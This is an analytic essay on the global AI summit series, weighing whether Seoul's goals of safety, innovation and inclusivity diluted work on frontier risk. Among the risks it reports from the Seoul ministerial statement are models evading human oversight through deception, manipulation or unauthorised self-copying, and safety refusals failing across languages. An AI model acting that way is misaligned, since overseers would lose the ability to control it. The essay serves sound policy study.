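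The forum's main result was the Seoul AI Business Pledge. Fourteen companies joined it, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and six Korean firms, and Cisco followed in August. The science minister, Lee Jong Ho, called it a voluntary commitment to responsible development and "benefit-sharing", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*.

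The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), available in full in "The World and Japan" Database, has a part for each goal. On safety, the companies promised internal risk management and said they would consider the results of outside tests, such as those of a safety institute, "where appropriate". On innovation, they promised to train people through internships and to work with smaller firms in ways such as joint projects, innovation funds and technical advice. They also promised to keep investing in state-of-the-art models, though they would surely have done this anyway. On inclusivity, they promised to join international efforts to build capacity to develop and use AI, to support research labs and universities, and to open opportunities for developing countries. They also said their products should be culturally appropriate and "responsive to local needs".

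The pledge includes no sum of money, deadline or named country. Nobody could check it the way METR checked the frontier commitments, because one internship scheme and one university grant would arguably satisfy most of it.

The ministers went a little further on the same day. In the text published by the Australian government, they planned joint research and specialist training with developing countries, so that those countries could design AI as well as use it. They also committed to AI education and to easier access to AI resources for small firms, universities and individuals, though they did not set budgets either. In the part on safety, they recognised that testing methods should take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. This connects safety with inclusivity, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language.

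Korea stood to gain from this. Cho described the country as "a leading producer of both AI software and hardware", well placed for a special role in governance. Wang pointed to its home-grown large models and its semiconductors. Park Sang-ook, Yoon's senior secretary for science, hoped that leadership on AI norms would help Korea leap "into an AI G3 country", meaning one of the top three, according to Daum's *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*. Two years later, a different president, Lee Jae Myung, also had ambitions for Korea in AI and wanted to make it "irreplaceable" in AI supply chains, as Nguyen (2026) reports in *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains*.

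Korea sells memory chips and language models, so it has an obvious interest in making innovation a goal of AI governance. That interest does not make the argument wrong, since governments usually support institutions from which they expect something, and a host with no stake in AI might have put less effort into the second summit. But it does limit whom Korea could speak for. A chip exporter wants growing demand and compatible rules across countries, while a country with few data centres wants affordable access and some say over which AI systems arrive.

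### The complaint that Bletchley was too narrow

Another group had wanted a wider agenda before the first summit opened. On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals called the Bletchley meeting "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and union confederations that represent tens of millions of workers.

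Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, quotes the letter at length. The signatories complained that the summit was a "closed door event" and that the people most affected by AI had been pushed to its margins. They also complained that the organisers had dwelt on remote "existential risks" from systems built by the same corporations that now wanted to shape the rules, while people were already losing jobs to an algorithm or facing unfair profiling when they applied for a loan. They wanted affected communities to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", and they thought that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

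In a separate appeal, Amnesty International (2023) also urged the UK not to let "speculative discourses on 'existential threats'" lead the summit. Quartz reported that Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, called for action on "the full spectrum" of AI risks in a London speech that week. However, her examples of existential threats were cyberattacks and bioweapons, which the signatories might have called speculative.

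The letter challenged the summit's legitimacy in both of Scharpf's senses. The missing seats concern input legitimacy, while the choice of subject concerns output legitimacy, because a union whose members are losing work to software will not think a summit effective if it deals only with bioweapons.

Seoul dealt better with the complaint about what the summits discussed than with the complaint about who took part. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, who had publicised the letter, told Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* that the main positive of Seoul was its wider scope, which covered more known harms and relied less on speculation. His example was an £8.5 million British research programme on "systemic" AI safety, the study of how AI affects society as a whole. He hoped it would cover work, public services and market concentration. But he still saw the companies' voluntary commitments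 as a way to stave off real regulation. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, thought that the lack of unions and civil society had "not necessarily been remedied".

This approval is weaker support for the three goals than it first appears. Cantwell-Corn praised a broader idea of safety, and the British government could have funded the same research even if safety had been the summit's only goal. Nothing in his comments suggests that he wanted innovation on the agenda. The letter had complained that a handful of large companies was smothering innovation, but the Declaration does not include the Korean charter's article on monopolies, which addressed that worry.

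### The argument from reciprocity

The most ambitious case for the three goals has to do with frontier risk itself. Its supporters hold that a summit can achieve more on frontier risk if it also offers countries something else. The argument has four steps:

1. AI affects every state, but only a few states host the companies that build frontier models.
2. A state that hears only about restraint has little reason to join an agreement or to comply with it.
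3. Access to AI, help with skills and institutions, and economic growth give it a reason.
4. Rules on frontier risk will eventually need that state's cooperation.

Few people dispute the first step of the argument. The Seoul leaders recognised that AI would affect all states. As of January 2025, the frontier states were primarily the United States and China, while companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to catch up (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, 2025).

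Much of the rest of the case appeared before the Bletchley summit, in Sumaya Nur Adan's essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*. Adan argued that countries which take part early are more likely to stay committed. She argued that exclusion breeds mistrust, especially if the first rules concentrate on the spread of technology and seem to obstruct development. It also leaves room for rival coalitions, and she pointed to China's courting of developing countries and to an AI study group within BRICS, an alliance of large emerging economies. As precedents, she cited the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which rich countries had negotiated largely among themselves. Both failed, and she thought exclusion seemed to be the reason. These precedents only partly support her argument,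 because the decisive opposition came from participants in the negotiations. France left the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012.

People from developing countries make related points, with a different emphasis. At an intergovernmental dialogue covered by Tech Policy Press, a Pakistani delegate said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. A South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. At an event described in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, Abhishek Singh of the Indian government's AI Mission said that everyone agrees on the need for safe AI and that the hard part is building tools and benchmarks, particularly for many languages. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group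 Digital Futures Lab, argued at the same event that organisations in the Global South can spot risks in real use that laboratory tests miss.

In a report for the campaign group Encode Justice (2025), contributors from eight countries of the Global South asked richer countries to help set up safety institutes in the South. Podar (2025), in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, summed up their view that inclusion strengthens "the legitimacy of international agreements". Cai and Guan, scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, are more demanding. They say the anchor of inclusive governance is "not seats at the table but capability provision". Adding a developing country to a list of signatories is easy, they write, compared with enabling it to evaluate models and obtain computing power.

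These speakers and writers mostly ask for a share in making the rules and the means to apply them. They do not present safety as a burden for which they should be compensated. The idea of trading benefits for restraint comes more from policy researchers thinking about how to get countries to comply.

### Does restraint need a reward?

The Bletchley Declaration is some evidence against the claim that states need a reward to join. Governments from every region signed it, though it centred on frontier risk. It is an imperfect test, however, because it included some encouragement for developing countries and states gave up nothing by signing.

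The claim is stronger for compliance than for joining. Other governments might ask a country with several large data centres and no frontier developer to make the operators check who is renting large amounts of computing power. The inspectors would cost money, and some customers would take their business abroad. If every other country carries out the checks, this one is almost as safe without them, and if no other country does, its own checks achieve little. Either way, it has a reason to skip them. A benefit that it receives only if it carries out the checks would give it a reason to comply.

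Dennis and colleagues describe this mechanism when they suggest "tying access to benefits to compliance with safety protocols". The Seoul texts set no such condition, so the summit could earn goodwill at most. The ministers said that countries should share the benefits of AI equitably, and presumably this applied even to countries that ignored every safety measure in their statement.

Conditions would also cause problems. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefits to pressure weaker ones into policies against their interests. A critique in Tech Policy Press raises a similar worry, that the United States could share AI in ways that reinforce its own dominance and leave other countries with little autonomy. Conditions are also in tension with what the Global South speakers want, since a country that must obey to receive benefits has less say over the rules. Chatham House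 prefers what it calls "digital self-determination", in which people control how others develop and use technology in their communities. As an example of the danger, it cites Rwanda, where the government had made a British company, Babylon, responsible for many basic health services. Patients lost some of those services when Babylon ran into financial trouble in 2023.

Sharing AI can also increase frontier risk if it gives more people access to systems with dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with low-risk help, such as digital infrastructure and applications for development. But advanced chips and the most capable models are probably the bigger incentive.

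A later essay co-written by Adan gives another reason to doubt the claim. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that investments in safety and security enable innovation in emerging economies rather than hinder it. If they are right, these countries have their own reasons to want safety measures and do not need concessions to agree to them. That would weaken the case for innovation as a separate goal but strengthen the case for inclusivity, because a country needs people who know how to test a model before it can act on its interest in safety.

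### Do frontier rules need everyone?

Some measures plainly do not need wide participation. Testing a new frontier model before its release requires little more than the cooperation of the developer and its home government. Adan sets out the case for small groups fairly before she argues against it. Small groups agree faster, most of the global risk comes from a few countries, and the rules these groups make can spread later. For example, the EU's data protection law influenced legislation far beyond Europe, and a minimum tax that began in the OECD and the G20 grew to include more than 130 countries.

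Supporters of a broad agenda reply that AI capability spreads. Techniques become public, computing gets cheaper, and people can download some models and run them anywhere. Adan's best example is software for designing biological molecules. It needs comparatively little computing power, so many countries may already be able to build a harmful version, and if one country fails to stop publication, the whole world is exposed. United Nations University also warns that a company that finds safety audits too burdensome in one country might move its work to another with fewer rules, so which states matter depends partly on the rules themselves.

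The Chinese company DeepSeek has become a standard example of how AI capabilities spread. Its executives said American chip restrictions had pushed them to get high performance from less computing power, according to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data. The case shows that a few states cannot reliably keep a capability to themselves. It is weaker evidence about poorer countries, because China already had a strong AI industry. That difference matters less for misuse, because a criminal group only needs to obtain a model that someone else has trained.

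When the ministers at Seoul discussed chemical and biological weapons, they cited UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, which obliges every state to keep such weapons from non-state groups. The resolution supports the view that misuse is a problem for all countries. It also shows that a duty can be universal without offering states growth or technology in return, because the Security Council could impose it. A summit cannot impose duties, so it has to persuade states to accept them.

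Much therefore depends on how fast dangerous capabilities spread, and on whether one forum has to do both jobs. If the capabilities take ten years to spread, a small group can write the first rules and invite others later, but if they take one or two, it has to invite others while it is still writing. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects several institutions with different members, some universal and some confined to like-minded states. Under that arrangement, a few governments could agree on tests for the largest models while a wider body worked on misuse and access. Adan counters that first agreements can lock in features and framings that make wider support much harder to win later. She accepts that closed talks between the major powers have a place, but not for the discussions that matter most.

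## The case that the three goals weakened the focus on frontier risk

In May 2024, Allen and Adamson of CSIS saw "some merit" in the criticism that the added topics had diluted what made the Bletchley summit unique among many international meetings on AI. They still judged Seoul favourably overall, because it had kept up the momentum of the first summit and more countries were setting up safety institutes. Attendance was well below Bletchley's, which Semafor took as a sign of "diminishing interest in safety". Allen and Adamson thought lower numbers were to be expected at what the organisers had called a "mini summit".

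They were more worried about the next meeting, because French officials had told them that safety would be only one of five topics. President Emmanuel Macron had also spoken of an AI "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance, which suggested to them that safety might become just one part of the governance talks. Much of the case against the three goals is that Seoul could have been a good summit and still set a bad precedent.

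The Guardian's *Big Tech Has Distracted the World from the Existential Risk of AI* (2024) reports a harsher charge from Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. At the time of the summit, he argued that the industry was deliberately drawing attention away from existential risk to delay strict regulation, and he compared its lobbying to that of the tobacco companies. His argument concerns the companies' motives and does not explain why governments chose the three goals, which the Korean government had largely developed itself. Imane Bello, who led the institute's work on the summits, called the Seoul summit a success.

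The three goals could weaken the work on frontier risk even if every leader at Seoul sincerely cared about that risk. With three goals, the summits might duplicate other forums, spread leaders' attention too thinly, or let hosts substitute easy goals for a hard one.

### Duplication

The economist Lucia Velasco makes the argument from duplication most clearly in *The AI Summit Series*, an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Before the Paris summit, she listed six other events that senior people were already expected to attend each year, including the G7 and G20 summits, the World Economic Forum, and meetings run by the OECD and two UN agencies. Many of these dealt with AI broadly, but she knew of no other major forum that focused primarily on the most advanced systems. After Seoul, Bello had similarly told Computer Weekly that the summits were the only international forum where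 AI safety dominated the agenda.

The argument is that summit time adds more when ministers spend it on frontier risk than on the digital divide. The UN and the OECD already work on the digital divide, so an extra hour on it at a summit adds little, but no other meeting would replace an hour taken from a session on models that could help someone build a weapon.

The text of the Seoul Declaration partly supports this argument. In paragraph 8 the leaders named six other bodies through which they wanted to cooperate, so they knew how much work was going on elsewhere. In paragraph 2 they called for all three goals in "international discussions on AI governance". If this applies to each discussion separately, every forum has the same agenda and none can specialise. It could also mean that the discussions should cover the three goals between them, which would let one forum concentrate on frontier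 risk. But in paragraph 9 the leaders applied all three goals to the summits themselves.

Velasco's claim depends on the word "primarily". The G7's Hiroshima code already dealt with weapons and self-copying models, so frontier risk received some attention elsewhere. Rich countries also had a much better choice of forums in 2024 than poor ones, which could not join the G7 and mostly did not belong to the OECD. Poor countries have more choice now. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The duplication argument is therefore stronger today than it was at the Seoul summit.

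Dropping the duplicated subjects would not solve every problem, however. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) also describes a tangle of competing initiatives, but it recommends replacing symbolic gestures with enforceable commitments. A summit devoted entirely to frontier risk could still end without any.

### Scarce attention

If eleven leaders shared a two-hour session equally, each would have about eleven minutes to speak, or less than four minutes per goal if they covered all three. Velasco argues that top representatives cannot engage deeply with several subjects at one summit, so they either treat them all shallowly or neglect some.

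She also expects a wide agenda to discourage the most senior people from coming, since they cannot attend every AI event and will skip one that offers nothing distinctive. Hosts with small budgets will struggle to prepare every topic well, and as declarations on different subjects pile up, officials will lose track of what they have promised.

Before the Seoul summit, Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI had described how this decline could reinforce itself. *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit* warned that participants who lose sight of a forum's purpose tend to take part only as a formality. Governments watch one another as they decide whom to send, how much work to put into negotiations beforehand, and whether to sign anything bold, so one government's half-hearted effort encourages the same from others.

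One could reply that the total amount of attention is not fixed. A prime minister who would never fly to a meeting on model testing might come to one that also deals with investment, and hear about model testing there. Officials do most of the work between summits, and a ministry can assign different people to each goal. But the shortage of attention is most serious for decisions that only a leader can make, such as accepting a rule that will cost a national company money. Frontier risk probably requires more of these decisions than training schemes or research partnerships do.

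### Substitution

The three goals have equal standing in the Declaration, but reducing frontier risk is harder than promoting innovation or inclusivity. A summit host can promote innovation by announcing investments that companies already want to make, and can show some inclusivity by inviting more participants. Progress on frontier risk requires companies, and often rival governments, to accept limits.

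A summit host could unveil a new data centre, a scholarship fund for students from poorer countries and one afternoon panel on testing, and truthfully report that it had worked on innovation, inclusivity and safety. It could then present its summit as a continuation of Seoul. The Bletchley Declaration would have given less support for a similar claim, because its agenda was about the risks of frontier AI.

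Observers with different concerns agree that hosts have this much freedom. In an analysis published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the host's "commitment, resources, and priorities" determine where a summit succeeds and fails. The AI Now Institute (2026), a research group critical of the large technology companies, complains of an agenda that "bends erratically" to individual states and firms. But this freedom also weakens the argument, because a host that can do as it likes does not need the Seoul wording. At most, the wording can make it less embarrassing to drop frontier risk. The leaders did not include a sentence reserving time for frontier risk at every summit, which would have prevented that.

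Having more than one goal does not in itself weaken a focus on risk. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has a "dual mandate". Its statute requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military ends. Its safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but they are now extensive, and 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to the agency. Belfield wants a similar agency for AI that would promote access while setting and monitoring safety standards.

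The agency's two goals are harder to separate than those in the Seoul Declaration, because its safeguards apply to the help it provides. A government at a summit can promote innovation without acting on safety. The agency also has a treaty and inspectors, so its record shows that two goals can coexist in a strong institution but is weaker evidence of how they fare in a voluntary meeting.

### The Oxford memo and its three options

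Velasco was also the first author of a policy memo on how to organise the summits, with Robert Trager of Oxford University as senior author and 28 others. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) argues that the governance of advanced AI, roughly what this debate calls frontier AI, should remain the core of the series. The memo came out on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, but appeared on a preprint server only in January 2026. Its comments on Paris are therefore predictions, although the later date can make them look as if they were written after the summit.

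They describe three possible scopes for the series:

1. **Governance of advanced AI.** This is the Bletchley approach. It allows concentrated work on risk, but participants may feel that it dwells on the negative.
2. **Governance of advanced AI, plus opportunities.** The summit also considers what the same systems could do for science and the public, and who gets access to them. The memo gives Seoul as the precedent.
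3. **Governance of advanced AI, plus other topics.** The summit takes in subjects that do not depend on advanced AI, such as general cybersecurity and misinformation. The memo puts Paris here, because of its planned tracks on subjects such as the future of work and culture.

A session on using a frontier model to find new medicines belongs to the second option, while a session on how newspapers should label doctored photographs belongs to the third, since cheap software can produce those. Velasco and colleagues feared that the third option would bring in a much larger group of technology companies and draw the summits into disputes about social media.

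Under this scheme, Seoul was still acceptable. The memo says the second option could attract more participants while keeping "a clear focus on advanced AI". Velasco's own essay is more critical, and treats the addition of innovation and inclusivity as part of the widening that blurred the identity of the series. Whether Seoul counts as the start of the dilution depends partly on which of its documents one reads. The wording of the Declaration seems closer to the essay's view, because its passages on innovation and inclusion are about AI in general. The company commitments fit the memo's account better.

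The memo's main historical example of a clear scope is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Velasco and colleagues attribute its success only "partly" to that scope. The agreement also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and governments set up a fund in 1990 to help them pay for the change. Its membership eventually became universal, so it gives little support to the idea that a narrow subject needs a small group of members. It is a good precedent for a summit that deals only with frontier risk, and also for using benefits to bring poorer countries into that work.

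### Two tracks with different members

The memo nevertheless proposes a small group, Track 1, to deal with advanced AI. Its members would be chosen for their AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, expert talent or regulatory frameworks. Leading companies could attend as observers. Track 2 would discuss how AI can serve the public interest and would be open to many more countries.

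| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance and safety of advanced AI | Opportunities and effects on society |
| Who takes part | A core group that meets set criteria, with leading AI companies | Countries that the host invites or a Track 1 committee proposes |
| Who sets the agenda | Track 1 members | The host |
| Political declarations | The main effort goes here | Other kinds of results |

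The proposed core group has sixteen members: the ten countries and the EU that adopted the Seoul Declaration, plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. Belfield, a co-author of the memo, had already observed that the summits ran on "twin tracks", a large one that included China and a small one for US allies. The memo would move China into the small group, which makes sense for a forum on frontier models.

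But the plan would not recreate the Bletchley summit, because the proposed Track 1 leaves out thirteen of the countries that joined the Bletchley Declaration, including Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Rwanda. No African or Latin American country is on the list. Kenya is also missing, although the memo names it as a member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Switzerland is missing too, and because only Track 1 countries could bid to host, it could not have hosted the 2027 summit.

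Under this arrangement, poorer states could easily end up discussing AI's benefits while others decided what to do about its dangers. Track 1 would also choose the hosts. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (April 2026), a report on consultations about the next summit, concluded that inclusivity "must be designed as a process, not treated as an event feature". People consulted for it repeatedly asked for openness about who sets the agenda and who selects the participants. A second track does not meet that request if members of the first make the important choices.

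Velasco and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say a selective group would probably lose legitimacy, and cite the complaint about "a small club of rich countries" deciding for everyone else. They accept this risk because they think a small group can reach agreements that a large one cannot, and because countries with fewer resources already have a say in other institutions.

Yoshua Bengio signed the memo, as did Sumaya Nur Adan, who had argued for including the Global South early, and researchers from Beijing and Shanghai. But according to the memo, authorship did not imply agreement with every recommendation, so the thirty signatures don't show that all thirty people supported two tracks. The signatories knew the subject well, but some were also judging their own work or proposing a role for their employer. Henry de Zoete, one of the main co-authors, had led the British government's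 work on Bletchley and helped to negotiate the Seoul summit, and two others worked at Google DeepMind, which could expect a place in Track 1.

### Should the summits return to Bletchley's subject?

The argument came up again in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit. *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that the widening agenda had diluted the original strength of the series "and with it its potential for meaningful progress". It credits the small groups at Bletchley and Seoul with concrete commitments and says the change of course came at Paris. It also describes safety as the "sole focus" of the first two summits, which is wrong about Seoul. Still, the article shows that a firm critic of the later summits could see Seoul as a success for safety.

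Velasco told Transformer that an AI superpower had no incentive to discuss national security with a country far behind in AI development. She thought it made no sense to discuss a new model's signs of "rogue behavior" with every government. Her co-author Nicolas Miailhe worried about the seven working groups at New Delhi and said a good consultant would advise the hosts to push one thing, "maybe two".

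Abhishek Singh, one of the Indian organisers, rejected the criticism. He told Transformer that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park", and that although the risks were real, "the worst has not come true" in the past two years. This is a weak argument, because the danger is expected to grow with the models' abilities. Transformer noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned a week earlier that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models. Rachel Adams of the South Africa-based Global Centre on AI Governance made the better point that mainstream discussion of AI safety had not adequately included the Global South's expertise and realities, which is a reason to widen the discussion of safety itself.

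Another reply is that the innovation goal, rather than inclusivity, weakened the focus on frontier risk. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (April 2026), Alanoca and Okolo criticised the New Delhi summit for moving away from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions. They also thought its inclusion was largely for show, since civil society groups had little part in the main discussions. They recommend that the Geneva summit give these groups a role in designing the agenda and help people with the cost of attending. If they are right, innovation displaced both safety and inclusivity, and returning to a small, closed forum would further reduce inclusivity without correcting the emphasis on innovation.

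A return to Bletchley's agenda would revive a dispute over its focus on frontier AI. The groups behind the open letter to Sunak objected to that focus, and the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked governments before the summit to define safety broadly. The institute argued that systems far behind the frontier can cause unexpected harm when people use them in new settings, especially without testing.

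Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who shares the concern about frontier risk, gave up on returning the summits to that focus. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), he argues that trying to combine extreme risks, faster AI development, inclusivity and social harms at one summit would produce "watered down outputs" on all of them. He would prefer the UK and the United States to work together on testing and then bring in allies, with countries such as Singapore helping to engage China. He also thinks the United States would join a narrow process more readily because it would not require broad regulation across society.

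This plan avoids the audience problem at the summits, but the members of a narrow forum might write an excellent testing standard that governments outside the group have no reason to adopt. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have to follow it. A summit at least gives leaders a public deadline. One governance expert told Transformer that the main thing was to keep the summits going, so that a forum would exist if something bad happened and governments needed to act together.

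### What each side should expect

The two sides make different predictions about what happened after the leaders adopted the three goals.

| What to check | If the goals caused dilution | If they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier commitments | New promises become rarer or vaguer, and later hosts stop asking about the old ones | Companies and governments keep the Seoul promises, and later summits build on them |
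| Participation | More people come, but frontier states send less senior representatives or sign less | Frontier states stay involved, and new countries join the work on testing and severe risks |
| Later agendas | Frontier risk loses its place in the main programme, and hosts point to the other goals | Frontier risk keeps a place in the main programme beside the other subjects |

Some of these checks were due by the French summit. The ministers at Seoul hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready by then, and the companies had promised safety frameworks. Before the result of the second summit was known, Garfinkel and colleagues had also said that it should share early findings from the scientific report on AI safety, show what governments and companies had done since Bletchley, and begin a long-term plan for the series of summits.

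Elections, competition between countries and the preferences of the French and Indian hosts could all have reduced the focus on frontier risk after May 2024, so a decline alone would not show that the three goals were responsible. If scarce attention was the cause, some loss should already be visible at Seoul, where the leaders first divided their time among three goals. If substitution was the cause, later hosts should have cited innovation and inclusivity to justify giving less time to frontier risk. A host that neglected inclusivity as well as safety would fit the substitution explanation less well, because its own priorities would explain the decline without the Seoul Declaration.

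High attendance also does not prove supporters of the three goals right. If the countries that the wider agenda attracted took no part in testing models or controlling misuse, the agenda may have increased attendance without improving safety.

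## Did frontier risk lose ground at Seoul itself?

The documents from the Seoul summit give mixed evidence on whether the three goals took attention away from frontier risk. The word "frontier" appears in only one sentence of the leaders' Declaration. But over the same two days, the ministers and the companies wrote about frontier risk at length, and the ministers were more specific than the governments at Bletchley had been.

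### What the ministers wrote

The Seoul Ministerial Statement has a part for each of the three goals, followed by a short part on next steps. The table compares the statement's description of frontier risk with the Bletchley Declaration's.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Special concern about biotechnology, with no mention of weapons | Models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them |
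| Hacking and disinformation | Special concern about cybersecurity; frontier AI may amplify disinformation | No mention of either |
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Models that evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting themselves without permission |
| Size of the harm | "Serious, even catastrophic" | "Severe" |
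| Testing | Developers have a strong responsibility to test their systems | Governments have an increasing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" |
| When a risk is too high | No mention | A plan for proposals on thresholds before the French summit |

The Seoul wording is easier to act on. A general concern about biotechnology leaves testers to decide what to test, whereas the ministers gave them a specific question, whether a model gives non-state actors real help with a chemical or biological weapon. The ministers also distinguished what a model can do from what it tends to do. They mentioned only "capability" for weapons, presumably because a human supplies the intention, but wrote "capability or propensity" for oversight, since a model that can deceive its operators is much more worrying if it often tries.

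Unlike the earlier text, the ministers' text doesn't use the word "catastrophic" or mention cyberattacks, which METR lists among the most common threats in companies' published safety policies.

Safety also takes up most of the space. In the Australian government's copy, the part on safety has about 685 words in six paragraphs, compared with about 345 in four for innovation and about 265 in three for inclusivity. About 450 of the words on safety deal specifically with frontier AI. The word "frontier" occurs thirteen times in the statement, always in the part on safety or in the next steps, compared with eight times at Bletchley.

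The verbs are less favourable to safety. The ministers wrote four times that they were "committed" to something, always about innovation or inclusivity, such as AI education or easier access to AI resources for small firms. In the part on safety they mostly "recognize", "acknowledge" and "affirm", and occasionally "plan". The argument from substitution predicts this pattern, because a training scheme is easier to promise than a limit on a national company. But the ministers did "resolve" to support future scientific reports on AI risk, and the only dates they set were for frontier risk. They looked forward to the final scientific report and wanted proposals on thresholds, both before the French summit.

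The ministers used "threshold" to mean the level at which a frontier model's risk would be severe without safeguards. They planned to identify such levels with companies, civil society and academics, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". Computer Weekly's headline, *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, overstated this, because the ministers planned only to develop proposals. The Paris summit's statement contained no shared thresholds. According to METR, the EU's code of practice and a new Californian law still left developers to define their own at the end of 2025.

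The developers' own thresholds differ a good deal. For one of its thresholds on biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks how much harm a model would add in reference scenarios, compared with a world that has no generative AI. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not the other's, and an outsider could not tell from the two companies' results whose model was more dangerous.

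### The company commitments

The sixteen companies at Seoul promised safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to seek advice on the thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments, and to explain how they had chosen them. If their approach changed, they would publicly explain why. The full text on AGORA does not mention innovation or inclusivity. Its closest commitment to either is a promise to use frontier AI to help with "the world's greatest challenges".

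The dates of the frameworks suggest that the promise had an effect. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version that could be found. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, Google DeepMind only four days before. Naver and Magic followed in June and July 2024. Seven more companies published in February 2025, six of them by the last day of the Paris summit. That cluster is hard to explain without the deadline.

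As of September 2026, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, and no others had joined them since February 2025. None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and none is on Zhu's list of twelve. IBM has summarised its existing practices, and Samsung has a safety framework for on-device AI, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* does not count either document as a framework for severe risks.

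A published framework may still fall short of what its company promised. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve policies, and conditions for halting development in eight. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework earned about a third of the marks. Stelling and colleagues allow that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they found the commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its promises.

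Companies have since loosened many of these commitments. Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments across twelve framework revisions by seven companies, and judged that three-quarters of them weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had tied one threshold to AI research going about twice as fast as in 2020–2024, but later dropped the figure. But the companies also added 173 new commitments.

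Companies have also done poorly on their Seoul promise to explain changes in public. Where they published an account of a revision, 64 per cent of the material changes were either missing from it or covered only by a general description. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The exact shares are uncertain because Zhu relied on language models for much of the coding and no one else independently checked the judgements.

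Seven reviewers convened by the Future of Life Institute reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns on this subject, so its panel is not neutral, but Zhu found a change in the same direction using a different method.

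This retreat matters for frontier risk because it affects the strictest promise anyone made in Seoul. But it is a poor test of the three goals, because the companies never adopted them in their commitments. A company that wants to release its next model before a competitor also has a reason to loosen its framework, whatever governments have declared.

### From a statement of intent to a network

Officials launched the network of safety institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after the leaders at Seoul called it a "shared ambition". Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. Germany and Italy had backed the annex but were not separate members. Kenya joined although it had not taken part in the leaders' session at Seoul.

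The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) affirmed the Seoul annex in its mission statement and set four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Inclusion meant sharing information and technical tools with countries at all levels of development, so that more people could take part in safety work. The members said that safety would support innovation, but did not make innovation a priority.

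The members had carried out three joint tests by July 2025. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot led by the institutes of the United States, the UK and Singapore before the launch. Singapore, Japan and the UK then led a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). That test followed up the ministers' point in Seoul that testing should take account of linguistic diversity, and it is probably the best example of inclusivity improving safety work.

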